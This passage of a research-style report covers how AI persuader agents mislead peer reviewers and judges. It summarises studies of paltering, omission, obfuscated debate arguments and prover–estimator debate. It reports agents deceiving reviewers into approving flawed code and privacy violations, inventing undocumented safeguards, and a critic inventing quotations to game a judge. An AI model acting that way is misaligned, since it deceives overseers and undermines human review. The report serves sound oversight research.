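A group can reduce this risk by controlling what the checker sees. The persuader would submit its claim and evidence separately from its argument, and the checker would receive only the claim, the evidence and the question the group has to answer. The checker would have to say what in the evidence supports the claim before seeing any argument. In the stadium example, it would see the question and the word "building", but not the two reasonable sentences that came before that word. Some claims need an explanation, such as why a test covers a particular risk. For those, the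 checker could record a verdict before reading the explanation, then report any change of mind and the new evidence that caused it.

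## True evidence for a false conclusion

Hiding the persuader's argument protects a checker from clever wording, but the persuader can still mislead the checker by choosing which evidence to present. The case for this defense assumes that individually true claims do not lead to a false conclusion (premise 4). A persuader can break this assumption in at least four ways.

| Method | Example from the shop's team | What a check of each claim misses |
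|---|---|---|
| Omission | The author reports the 39 test orders that went through, but not the one that vanished | The lost order |
| Biased sampling | The author tests only phones bought this year | The phones that nobody tested |
| Misleading framing | The author reports a "97.5% success rate" instead of one lost order in 40 | How much the failure matters |
| Bad inference | "The manual lists the old format as optional, so no customer uses it" | The step from "optional" to "unused" |

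A complete log of test runs would expose the omission but not the biased sample, because the author never ran the test that would have failed. When the problem is framing or bad inference, the peers may have every relevant fact and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Training for persuasion encourages agents to mislead with real evidence. In their simulated trials, Wei and colleagues counted fabrication separately from misrepresentation, which distorts evidence that is on the list. Both became more common during training, and misrepresentation was among the tactics most strongly associated with a rise in the juror's belief. Blocking only fabrication would leave a trained persuader with another tactic that seems to work. In MixTalk, Grok likewise moved from lying to omission when the receiver could see whether each claim was true.

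### Three studies out of ten

Suppose ten equally good studies have tested a conclusion. Three support it and seven contradict it. A persuader cites only the three, and a peer opens them and confirms that every citation is accurate.

This calculation of what the peer should believe assumes that each study independently has a 70% chance of supporting the conclusion if the conclusion is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The peer starts with a 50% belief in the conclusion. Each supporting study then multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each contradicting study divides them by 7/3.

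If the peer treats the three studies as a random sample, the odds become (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, and its confidence rises to 93%. If it saw all ten, the odds would be (7/3)³⁻⁷, or about 0.034 to 1, and its confidence would fall to 3%.

A peer that knows the persuader selected the studies also needs to know how they were selected. Suppose it knows that ten studies exist and that the persuader may cite three. Three supporting citations then show only that at least three of the ten studies support the conclusion. At least three will do so 99.8% of the time if the conclusion is true and 61.7% of the time if it is false, so the peer's confidence should be 0.998 / (0.998 + 0.617), or 62%.

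| What the peer knows or assumes | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| The three studies are a random sample | 93% |
| The persuader picked three supporting studies out of ten | 62% |
| The persuader picked three supporting studies out of thirty | 50% |
| The persuader cited every supporting study out of ten | 3% |

The peer can ask for a fourth supporting study. If the persuader has searched all ten studies and cannot produce one, the other seven must contradict the conclusion, and the probability that the conclusion is true falls from 62% to 3%. This works only if the peer knows roughly how many studies there are.

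Language models may not make this adjustment unprompted. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models answering science questions stayed confident when their evidence was incomplete or partly contradictory, as long as it contained enough correct sentences.

### Agents misled by true fragments

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether true statements alone can mislead agents. The experiment used 1,090 Twitter rumors from six news events, all with fact-checking labels of false or unverified. One model selected true material and wrote a narrative, a second split it into short posts and chose their order, and a third checked the posts against the source records. No post could present the rumor as established. Another model then read the posts, wrote a report, and judged whether the posts supported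 the rumor.

Twelve of the fourteen tested models accepted the rumors in more than 65% of runs. In one case, the posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the start of the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths.

Acceptance of the rumors depended heavily on how the material was arranged. For the rumors about *Charlie Hebdo*, acceptance was 77.0% with the full procedure and 26.8% when a single prompt produced the posts. Two of the smaller models accepted more rumors when asked to reason step by step.

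Adding agents helped little, since they all read the same selection of posts and brought no additional evidence. When five agents voted, the majority accepted 60% to 75% of the rumors, depending on the group of models. A judge that read the posts and all five agents' reports accepted 58% to 70%.

These rates probably overstate the danger somewhat. Most of the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and some of the unverified rumors may have been true. In some of the published examples, the posts came close to stating the rumor. For the rumor that a gunman had converted to Islam, the posts mentioned reports of a conversion.

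### Debaters who had to keep to the facts

In a debate, an opponent can challenge a misleading use of the facts. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this solves the problem, using four detective stories whose culprits were known. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each retold the case, made its argument and gave a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the story's facts but could not invent any or bring in outside evidence.

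The researchers wrote one plain debate per story and sixteen versions in which one side used a technique aimed at a known weakness in human judgment. Each of 369 people read one debate and picked the culprit, with a bonus for a correct answer. The table shows the estimated shift toward the side using the technique, whether or not that side was right.

| Technique | What the debater did | Shift in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
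|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early fact as the point of reference | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Added another supporting reason with its facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four combined | – | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

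The combined effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any single technique. The length-based technique also added real evidence, so some of its effect may have been reasonable.

The 8.6 points apply to debates that Liu and colleagues chose for their effect. They first showed each manipulated debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. In one story, three of the six models identified the culprit in the plain debate. Four or five did so when the culprit's accuser used a manipulation technique, and only one or two did when the other side used one. Because the debates were selected this way, the results show that such techniques can sway models, but not how often they do.

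Speaking order made a bigger difference than the techniques. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Only 30% could say which side had used a technique, and those who could were less likely to choose that side (48%, compared with 63% of the others). People whose explanations centered on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, though this may be because they read more carefully.

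### What a verified quotation proves

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models argue about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. A program marked quotations as verified if their wording matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

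| What the judge received | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two possible answers | 48% | 60% |
| Arguments from one adviser, who was wrong half the time | 54% | 78% |
| Arguments from two opposing debaters | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then read the transcripts of the cases that human judges got wrong. In 74% of the mistakes made with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser defending the wrong answer. The adviser often quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. Judges asked for contrary evidence but could not tell an honest adviser that had none from a dishonest one that was hiding it. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem in an earlier study of human judges by Julian Michael and colleagues.

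The quotations still helped, since model judges did worse when they saw only arguments. They did best when they saw only quotations, which suggests that the arguments accompanying true quotations mainly helped the side that was wrong.

The later paper *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) uses the same system, and its instructions to judges define a verified quotation as a direct match with the article's text. The mark therefore confirms a quotation's wording but not its context, so the 99% figure from the shop's survey would have received it.

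Dropping the marks would be worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training on feedback from a judge model, a critic learned to invent quotations instead of examining the mathematics, and it easily swayed the judge.

### Limiting a persuader to the truth

The best evidence that a truth constraint weakens persuasion comes from experiments on people, not AI agents. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for or against the theory and, in one experiment, to use only accurate and truthful arguments. People rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion.

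| | Standard GPT-4o | GPT-4o told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief when it argued for the theory | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Change in belief when it argued against the theory | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| Share of false claims when it argued for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |

The instruction cut the chatbot's power to promote conspiracy theories by more than 60% and barely affected its power to debunk them. A group would want this effect from an evidence requirement, but part of the reduction came from the chatbot refusing its task. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it refused, often arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

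When the chatbot did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. That figure is a better estimate of a hostile persuader's effect, because a hostile persuader would not switch sides when the facts contradicted its position. The figure may be somewhat too high, since the chatbot may have argued more often for theories with more true facts in their favor.

Much of the persuasion did not depend on false claims. In the quarter of conversations where the standard model's claims were most accurate, it still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as it did overall. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

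Corrections worked well on people. Those who had talked to the standard model believed the theory slightly less than they had at the start, once a second chatbot told them they had been misled and rebutted the false claims. But this kind of correction needs false claims to rebut, and a careful persuader would not make any.

### An opponent who supplies what was left out

An opponent can counter omission if it has access to the missing evidence, a reason to present it and the skill to pick out what matters. In Khan and colleagues' debates, human judges made mistakes most often because the honest debater chose poor quotations.

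The results for human judges are encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 with help from models that cited sources. They were right 70.1% of the time after hearing two models argue opposite sides and 60.0% of the time after hearing one adviser. When a wrong adviser contradicted people who had started out right, only about half kept their correct answer.

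The benefit of debate is less certain for agents than for people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debates about science and technology raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not help. With model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

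Khan and colleagues' model judges gained much more, probably because only the debaters could read the story. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also found that an opponent helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That condition is easiest to meet when the opponent has evidence the judge lacks, which is the situation omission creates. Most of the benefit came from the opponent's first statement. Adding rebuttals changed the verdict on fewer than 6% of questions, so a group may need only one round of objections.

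In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. This improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but slightly worsened those of stronger judges. The method requires both models to cooperate, which a persuader has no reason to do.

An opponent must also be allowed to cite enough evidence. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models a jury that naively treats the evidence it sees as a random sample, and finds that the jury still reaches the decision it would have made with full information when both litigants produce evidence. But an equal limit on citations can prevent this. If each side may cite three of the ten studies, a naive peer sees three for and three against and stays at 50%. If the opponent may cite all seven contradicting studies, the peer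 reaches the correct 3%.

### Searching for the other side

Without an opponent, the peers have to look for contrary evidence themselves, and models tend to look for confirmation. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models three numbers that followed a hidden rule. The models could test other triples before stating the rule, and they often chose triples that fitted their guess instead of ones that might refute it. Instructions that encouraged them to look for counterexamples raised the share of rules they discovered from 42% to 56%. Changing the instructions takes little effort, but nobody in the test was trying to mislead the models.

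A model may find contrary evidence and still not use it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that model judges gave one-sided verdicts even after listing the opposing evidence themselves, although their instructions allowed a verdict of "conflicting" for cherry-picked claims. A group could use a program to block a one-sided verdict whenever the judge's list contains evidence on both sides.

A random draw is harder for the persuader to influence than a search. If a peer draws three of the ten studies at random, at least two of them contradict the conclusion in 98 of the 120 possible draws, or 82%. Only one draw in 120 produces the persuader's three. The peer needs a complete list of the studies, and the persuader must not be able to edit that list. The peer also has to choose at random, because the persuader's framing would influence which titles seem most relevant.

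Several peers can each draw their own sample, but they should record their verdicts before comparing them. When Shu showed model judges made-up peer verdicts, 89.5% of the judges' changes were toward the majority verdict, which was random. Researchers do not seem to have tested random draws against a persuader that selects its evidence, so the case for random draws rests on the arithmetic.

### Checking the inference

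A better sample does not help when the facts are complete but the conclusion does not follow from them. Hu and colleagues built a monitor for this problem. A model labels each post by whether it would establish the claim if accurate, merely make it plausible, count against it, or have no bearing on it. A program raises an alarm if the posts strongly promote the claim but none establishes it. The agent then receives a warning along with the unchanged posts, and may answer "uncertain".

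The monitor flagged 91.1% of the misleading sets of posts and 4.4% of ordinary reporting on the same events. In a test with 158 rumors and 80 true claims, four models made the right decision 11 to 29 percentage points more often with the monitor. The gain was 6 to 14 points when the test used fictional names and newly generated posts.

Those gains are less impressive than they look, because accepting no claims at all would have been right in 158 of 238 cases (66%). With the monitor, the four models scored 68% to 77% when the names were fictional and lower when they were real. Some of the improvement may also have come just from adding the option to answer "uncertain".

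The monitor also has trouble with true claims. When true claims were presented in the same persuasive style, it found a post that established the claim in only 39% of cases, so it probably raised false alarms about many of the others. One reason is that it examines each post separately and cannot recognize a conclusion that follows from several facts together. Hu and colleagues suggest listing the premises a conclusion needs and linking each one to its source, but they have not tested this.

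Measuring how strongly each post affects a model would not distinguish misleading evidence from good evidence. Hu and colleagues found that removing the most influential post reversed the model's acceptance of a rumor in 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% for a random post. But the posts' influence varied in much the same way when they built narratives whose conclusions did follow from the evidence.

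A group can require the author to write out every step from the evidence to the conclusion as a separate claim. In the shop's team, the author would have to add the missing step between "the manual lists the old format as optional" and "the team can safely delete the code", which is the traffic claim that nobody on the team can check.

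## Claims that nobody in the group can check

A team that writes out every step can see which claim it has no evidence for, but it still has to decide what to do about it. The shop's reviewers, for example, must decide on a change whose safety depends on traffic they cannot see. Their options depend on why they cannot check the claim, because they can remove some obstacles with a phone call but cannot remove others at all.

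### Why a group cannot check a claim

| Kind of claim | Example from the shop's team | Would more access, time or money help? |
|---|---|---|
| Private or inaccessible fact | "No customer's app still sends orders in the old format." | Access would settle it at once |
| Future event | "The last old phones will update before the holiday season." | Only time settles it. Money buys a better forecast |
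| Judgment or value | "Simpler code is worth losing a few customers." | No, though it may contain facts that someone can check |
| What would have happened otherwise | "If we had kept the old server, it would have crashed in last year's sale." | Partly. The team can replay recorded orders on the old server, but cannot rerun the sale |
| Argument too long or costly to follow | "These 1,000 steps show that no order ever reaches the deleted code." | Yes in principle, though the cost may exceed what the decision is worth |

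Many statements combine several kinds of claim, and it helps to separate them. "Simpler code is worth losing a few customers" depends partly on how many customers the shop would lose, which is a fact about the traffic. Once someone has supplied that number, whoever is responsible for the shop's revenue can decide whether the simpler code is worth the loss. Claims about what would have happened are harder to check, because even a perfect record covers only what did happen. For future changes, the team can run both versions on randomly chosen customers and compare the results.

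A persuader has some control over whether its peers can check its claims. It can raise a point an hour before the deadline, when nobody has time to check it. It can also replace "no phone uses the old format", which one log file could refute, with "the risk is negligible", which no single record contradicts.

### Persuading a reviewer that has the documents

The experiments by Smith and colleagues show how much room such claims leave, even when the reviewer has a rulebook and working tools. They built five settings:

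| Setting | What the persuader wants | What the other agent can consult |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy review | Approval of a software feature that breaks data protection rules | The company's policy and the feature's documentation |
| Code review | Approval of code with a security flaw or a rounding error in invoices | The policy, the specification, the code and several sets of tests |
| Methodology review | Approval of a study report that omits a planned analysis and denies any change of plan | The plan, registered in advance, and the draft |
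| Scheduling | A meeting time that suits its own user | A calendar |
| Automated research | A switch of the other agent's research to an unproductive direction | A shared forum, leaderboard and workspace |

In the three reviews, six models took turns as the persuader against three models as the reviewer. Smith and colleagues ran each combination about 100 times per proposal under each set of instructions. In the baseline, the persuader presented the proposal and accepted the verdict. In the other conditions, Smith and colleagues instructed it to win approval through persuasion, deception or threats. The persuasion prompt allowed only documented facts, while the deception prompt allowed fabrication.

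The simplest measure of influence is the difference in approval between all conversations with a given prompt and all baseline conversations. Reviewers approved about 8% of baseline proposals. Instructing the persuader to deceive raised approval by 31.2 percentage points, instructing it to persuade by 18.9, and instructing it to threaten by only 5.7. Reviewers who rejected a proposal after a threat usually identified the threat and disregarded it. These figures include conversations in which the persuader refused or broke its instructions. In 57% of the persuasion conversations, the persuader made a false claim even though its prompt forbade it. The figures of about 35 and 18 points given earlier cover only conversations in which the persuader followed its prompt.

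Agents also influenced their equals. In scheduling, persuaders got their preferred time in 2.7% of baseline runs, 36.3% with persuasion and 69.7% with deception. Persuasion gained them little overall, because about a third of the negotiations with persuasion ended without a meeting. In automated research, where only persuasion was tested, it raised the share of agents that changed direction by 21 percentage points. Advice about which line of research will prove worthwhile is partly forecast and partly judgment, so the other agent had little to check it against.

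### When the documents are silent

Smith and colleagues also compared conversations in which a persuader told to deceive made a false claim with conversations in which it made none. They counted a claim as false only if the documents contradicted it.

| Setting | Approved, with a false claim | Approved, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy review | 48% | 16% |
| Code review | 48% | 44% |
| Methodology review | 19% | 14% |

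In the privacy review, the documents recorded exactly what was missing, so a persuader that relied only on them had few arguments for approval. One persuader claimed that the company's data protection officer had completed a required risk assessment that nobody had started. Reviewers had documents contradicting such claims but often approved anyway.

In code review, the persuader did not need to contradict anything. The reviewer could run a security test that exposed the flaw, but its severity depended on how the company would use the code, which the documents did not cover. Smith and colleagues read a random sample of 30 code-review approvals in which no false claim had been counted. In 24 of them, the reviewer had downgraded the problem at least partly because of an undocumented detail the persuader supplied, such as a network filter that admitted only certain addresses or a nightly job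 that corrected the kind of invoice error in question. The persuader later admitted inventing such a detail in only one case.

A test can therefore confirm a flaw while the decision still depends on a claim that nobody can check. In this case, the test established that the flaw existed, and the persuader then argued about how severe it was. Across the three reviews, reviewers reclassified the seriousness of a problem in about 60% of the approvals won by persuasion or deception, compared with 1% of baseline approvals.

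The comparison between conversations with and without false claims is observational, since nobody assigned the false claims at random. The conversations without them include those in which the persuader refused to deceive, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 69% of the time, and persuaders that refuse win few approvals. Differences like this may explain some of the gap in the privacy review.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as reviewer do not have this problem, because they compare the assigned prompts. On average across the six persuaders, the instruction to deceive lowered Sonnet's approval rate by about 2 points in the privacy review and raised it by about 30 in code review. The instruction to persuade lowered it by about 3 points in the privacy review and raised it by about 23 in code review. The settings differ in other ways, but one would expect this pattern from a reviewer that checks claims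 against the record and has no rule for claims the record does not mention.

A simple rule could have the reviewer judge severity from the documents and tests alone, and count an undocumented safeguard as absent until someone documents it. This would sometimes delay safe code. Smith and colleagues did not test this rule.

### Estimates with no right answer

In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) studied a judgment with no correct answer to check against. A model played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated how much a manufacturer should set aside for losses such as unpaid bills or warranty repairs. The manufacturer's management had recorded a lower figure than the audit team expected. Wang measured estimates on a scale where 0 is management's figure and 100 is the middle of the team's expected range.

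The model then received a message saying that someone had reviewed the estimate and thought it was too high or too low, with no further information. Depending on the version, this person was the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow senior associate, an associate from another firm or the client's finance chief. Wang tested twelve model settings, several of which used the same model at different levels of reasoning.

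The fellow associate's bare disagreement changed at least some estimates in all twelve settings except GPT-6 Astra. The average estimate shifted by a statistically significant amount in seven settings, or three after a correction for running many tests. Compared with a neutral request to confirm the estimate, the disagreement added 3 to 6 points of movement in most GPT-6 settings and 32 points in Gemma 4 with reasoning switched on. Because the cases have no correct estimate, these figures can't show whether the models became less accurate.

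Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 at every setting never lowered their estimates when the finance chief called them too high. The associate from another firm, who had no stake in the result, influenced the models about as much as the colleague did. Wang concludes that the models distinguish challengers with a stake from those without one. This protects a group from an open advocate, but the models would presumably treat a persuader that hides its interest like a disinterested colleague.

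When models changed their estimate after a challenge, they usually recalculated it from the case materials and mentioned the challenger only in a minority of cases. Someone who read only the final reasoning would usually see a calculation and no sign that the model had deferred. Wang recommends logging the whole exchange for this reason.

Wang also proposes instructing the model to ask for evidence when anyone disputes an estimate without giving any, and to keep the estimate until evidence arrives. The paper does not test whether models follow this instruction. Unlike a rule against ever changing an estimate, it allows the model to respond to evidence, which these models do. When management's explanation came with three supporting documents, first estimates were significantly closer to management's figure in eleven of the twelve settings, by 10 to 70 points.

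The timing of approvals in the three reviews suggests that a rule that a rejection stands until somebody brings new evidence could reduce the persuader's influence. By the reviewer's first reply, deception had raised approval by only 5 points and persuasion by 1.5. Most of the effect came later, as the persuader kept arguing. The first-reply figures may understate the influence that would remain under the rule, because a reviewer that had to decide immediately might have approved more often. Still, the rule would remove many of the persuader's opportunities.

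### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

Some claims come with a complete argument that is too long for anyone to check, and even an opponent may not be able to find the weak step. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, had people debate physics questions under strict rules. They found that a dishonest debater could often build what they called an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was at fault.

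Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two primes nobody has published. A quick mathematical test shows that it has factors without revealing them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has none, picks a number X of suitable size, and argues in two steps:

1. No prime factor is smaller than X.
2. No prime factor is larger than X.

One of the steps must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could use the same skill to find the factors, which no known practical method can do. If the opponent picks a step anyway, the dishonest debater splits it into two smaller ranges, and the opponent faces the same problem again.

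Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge, because the honest side could explain that testing for factors is easy and finding them is hard. The arguments about physics were more troubling, because they looked like honest ones. To build one, a debater asserts a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After the debater repeats this many times, a wrong answer rests on several false premises. Questioning the debater about the location of the flaw reveals nothing, because even the debater does not know which premises are false.

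Random checks help little when a single false step would ruin a long argument. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, a peer that checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. A peer that started out 50% confident in the argument should be only about 50.3% confident after all ten steps pass. To have a 95% chance of finding the false step, it would have to check 950 steps.

Random checks work better on an argument with many independent supports. If the conclusion of a 1,000-step argument would be wrong only when at least 300 steps were false, ten random checks would expose a wrong conclusion about 97% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can establish trust only in arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind.

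A shorter argument is not always available. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation can be short for an AI system but far too long to write out in a form people can judge.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a partial reply. In their protocol, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw and only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

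1. The prover answers a question, and the estimator states how likely it thinks each answer is.
2. The prover splits its argument into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

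The estimator gives a probability for a claim and later gives probabilities for the claim's parts. If the first probability conflicts with the later ones, or with the person's final verdict, the prover earns points if it predicted the direction of the error. It loses points for a wrong prediction.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still reject the main claim because one of them is false. The prover then has to beat these probabilities. If it bets that 90% is too low for some subclaim, it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, which averages to zero. It cannot do better without knowing which subclaim is false, so it gains nothing on average from the obfuscation.

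Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure a minimum reward against any estimator, and that an estimator can hold a dishonest prover close to what its rate of correct answers earns. The proofs need several assumptions:

- **Stability.** For the honest prover's guarantee, small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims must have only a limited effect on the main claim. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Serious flaws would have to turn up in a quarter of those favorable studies before the majority was in doubt, so the claim that most studies favor the drug is fairly stable. An argument whose 1,000 steps must all hold is not, because a one-in-a-thousand doubt about each step can add up to near certainty that one of them fails.
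- **A prover that knows its subject.** The honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim it might have to defend.
- **Comparable computing power.** The estimator needs somewhat more computation than the prover. The proven bound grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round. One factor in it is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten, so the argument has to branch narrowly.
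- **Sound judgment at the end.** The guarantees take the person's verdict on the final, simple claim as the truth.

The protocol tends to reject a true argument if it is unstable, because the protocol cannot distinguish it from a false argument with the same structure. That protects a group from being misled, but it sacrifices the long, unstable, true arguments that Barnes and Christiano could not tell apart from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might eventually submit mathematical steps as machine-checked proofs and debate only less exact evidence.

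The protocol is also some way from practical use. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, and three of the six authors later corrected it. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method of constructing one requires the true answers, so training would have to find one some other way. There are no experiments with language models yet. The guarantees apply to average rewards over many debates, so they do not ensure that the verdict in any single debate is correct. The protocol gives little direct protection to a group that meets somebody else's persuader once, though the group can still use the principle that an argument should have several supports and hold up if one fails.

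### Five acceptance rules compared

A group can ignore an unchecked claim, discount it, defer the decision, ask someone who can check it, or take only actions that can be undone. An invented example shows the drawback of each option.

Suppose a team faces 100 decisions like the shop's merge. In 80 of them the change is safe, and merging it gains 10 points. In the other 20 it is unsafe, and merging it loses 90 points. Honest authors know which changes are safe and call only those safe, while a persuader calls every change safe. The reviewers cannot check these claims. Without any information they should not merge, since merging would lose 10 points on average.

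If the team ignores every such claim, it stops the persuaders completely, but it merges nothing and scores 0. If it believes everyone and one author in ten is a persuader, it makes 80 good merges that earn 800 points and 2 bad ones that lose 180, for a total of 620. Nine tenths of the good merges the team loses by ignoring the claims come from honest authors.

The other rules need a few more assumptions:

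- To discount a claim, the team works out how likely it is to be true given the share of persuaders, and merges only if this exceeds 90%, the point at which merging pays.
- To defer, it waits for a monthly traffic report that settles the question. The delay reduces the gain from a safe change from 10 points to 6.
- To ask, it pays 3 points per claim for a reliable answer from someone who can see the traffic.
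- To limit the action, it switches the old code off without deleting it and restores it if orders fail. The gain from a safe change is then 8 points and the loss from an unsafe one 15.

| Rule | 10% persuaders | 50% persuaders | All persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Believe the claim | 620 | −100 | −1,000 |
| Discount the claim | 620 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer the decision | 480 | 480 | 480 |
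| Ask someone with access | 554 | 530 | 500 |
| Limit the action | 610 | 490 | 340 |

Different costs would change the order, but the table shows how much each rule depends on knowing who is honest. Believing the claims is best, or tied for best, when there are few persuaders, but it does very badly when there are many. The last three rules do slightly worse in an honest group but are still useful in a dishonest one.

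Ignoring a claim makes sense when a mistake would do severe, permanent harm, the claimant benefits from being believed, and nobody else can check the claim. It also makes sense to ignore long arguments that a single error would invalidate.

**Discounting** a claim looks as good as believing it when persuaders are rare, and never worse than ignoring it, but only because the calculation assumes that the team knows how common persuaders are. In the example, the team should stop merging once persuaders exceed about 44%. The relevant rate is how often a persuader is present when the change is unsafe. If persuaders are rare overall but turn up for every unsafe change, the claim carries no information and the team should ignore it. Discounting therefore works best with agents whose interests and track record the group knows. A program should apply the discount, because models do it badly. Most of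 the monitors Hu tested approved risky actions more often with a claim marked "unverified" than with no claim.

Deferring a decision works when the claim is about a future event or a hidden fact that will come out anyway. It doesn't help with a pure value judgment, which will be no easier to check later. Deferring also helps a persuader that wants the group to do nothing, so the group should set a date and decide in advance what happens if no evidence has arrived by then.

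**Asking** is usually the best rule for private facts. In the example, asking works better than believing once about 14% of authors are persuaders. The reviewers should choose whom to ask and write the question themselves, since a persuader could send them to an ally or ask whether there are "any significant problems" with the traffic. For value judgments, they should ask someone with the authority to decide. A persuader can also exhaust that person's patience with many minor claims, so the team should ask only about claims that would change its decision.

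**Limiting the action** does not require deciding who is honest, and it suits forecasts and claims about what would have happened, because a small trial produces new evidence. For example, an agent that recommends a new research direction could get a day's computing time instead of the whole budget. But the trial's effects must be reversible, not just the code change. The shop can restore the old message format in a minute, but it cannot recover the orders it lost in the meantime. It would also have to notice that orders were failing, and nobody in the team can see the live traffic. The trial therefore depends on someone who can see it, and that person could answer the original question directly.
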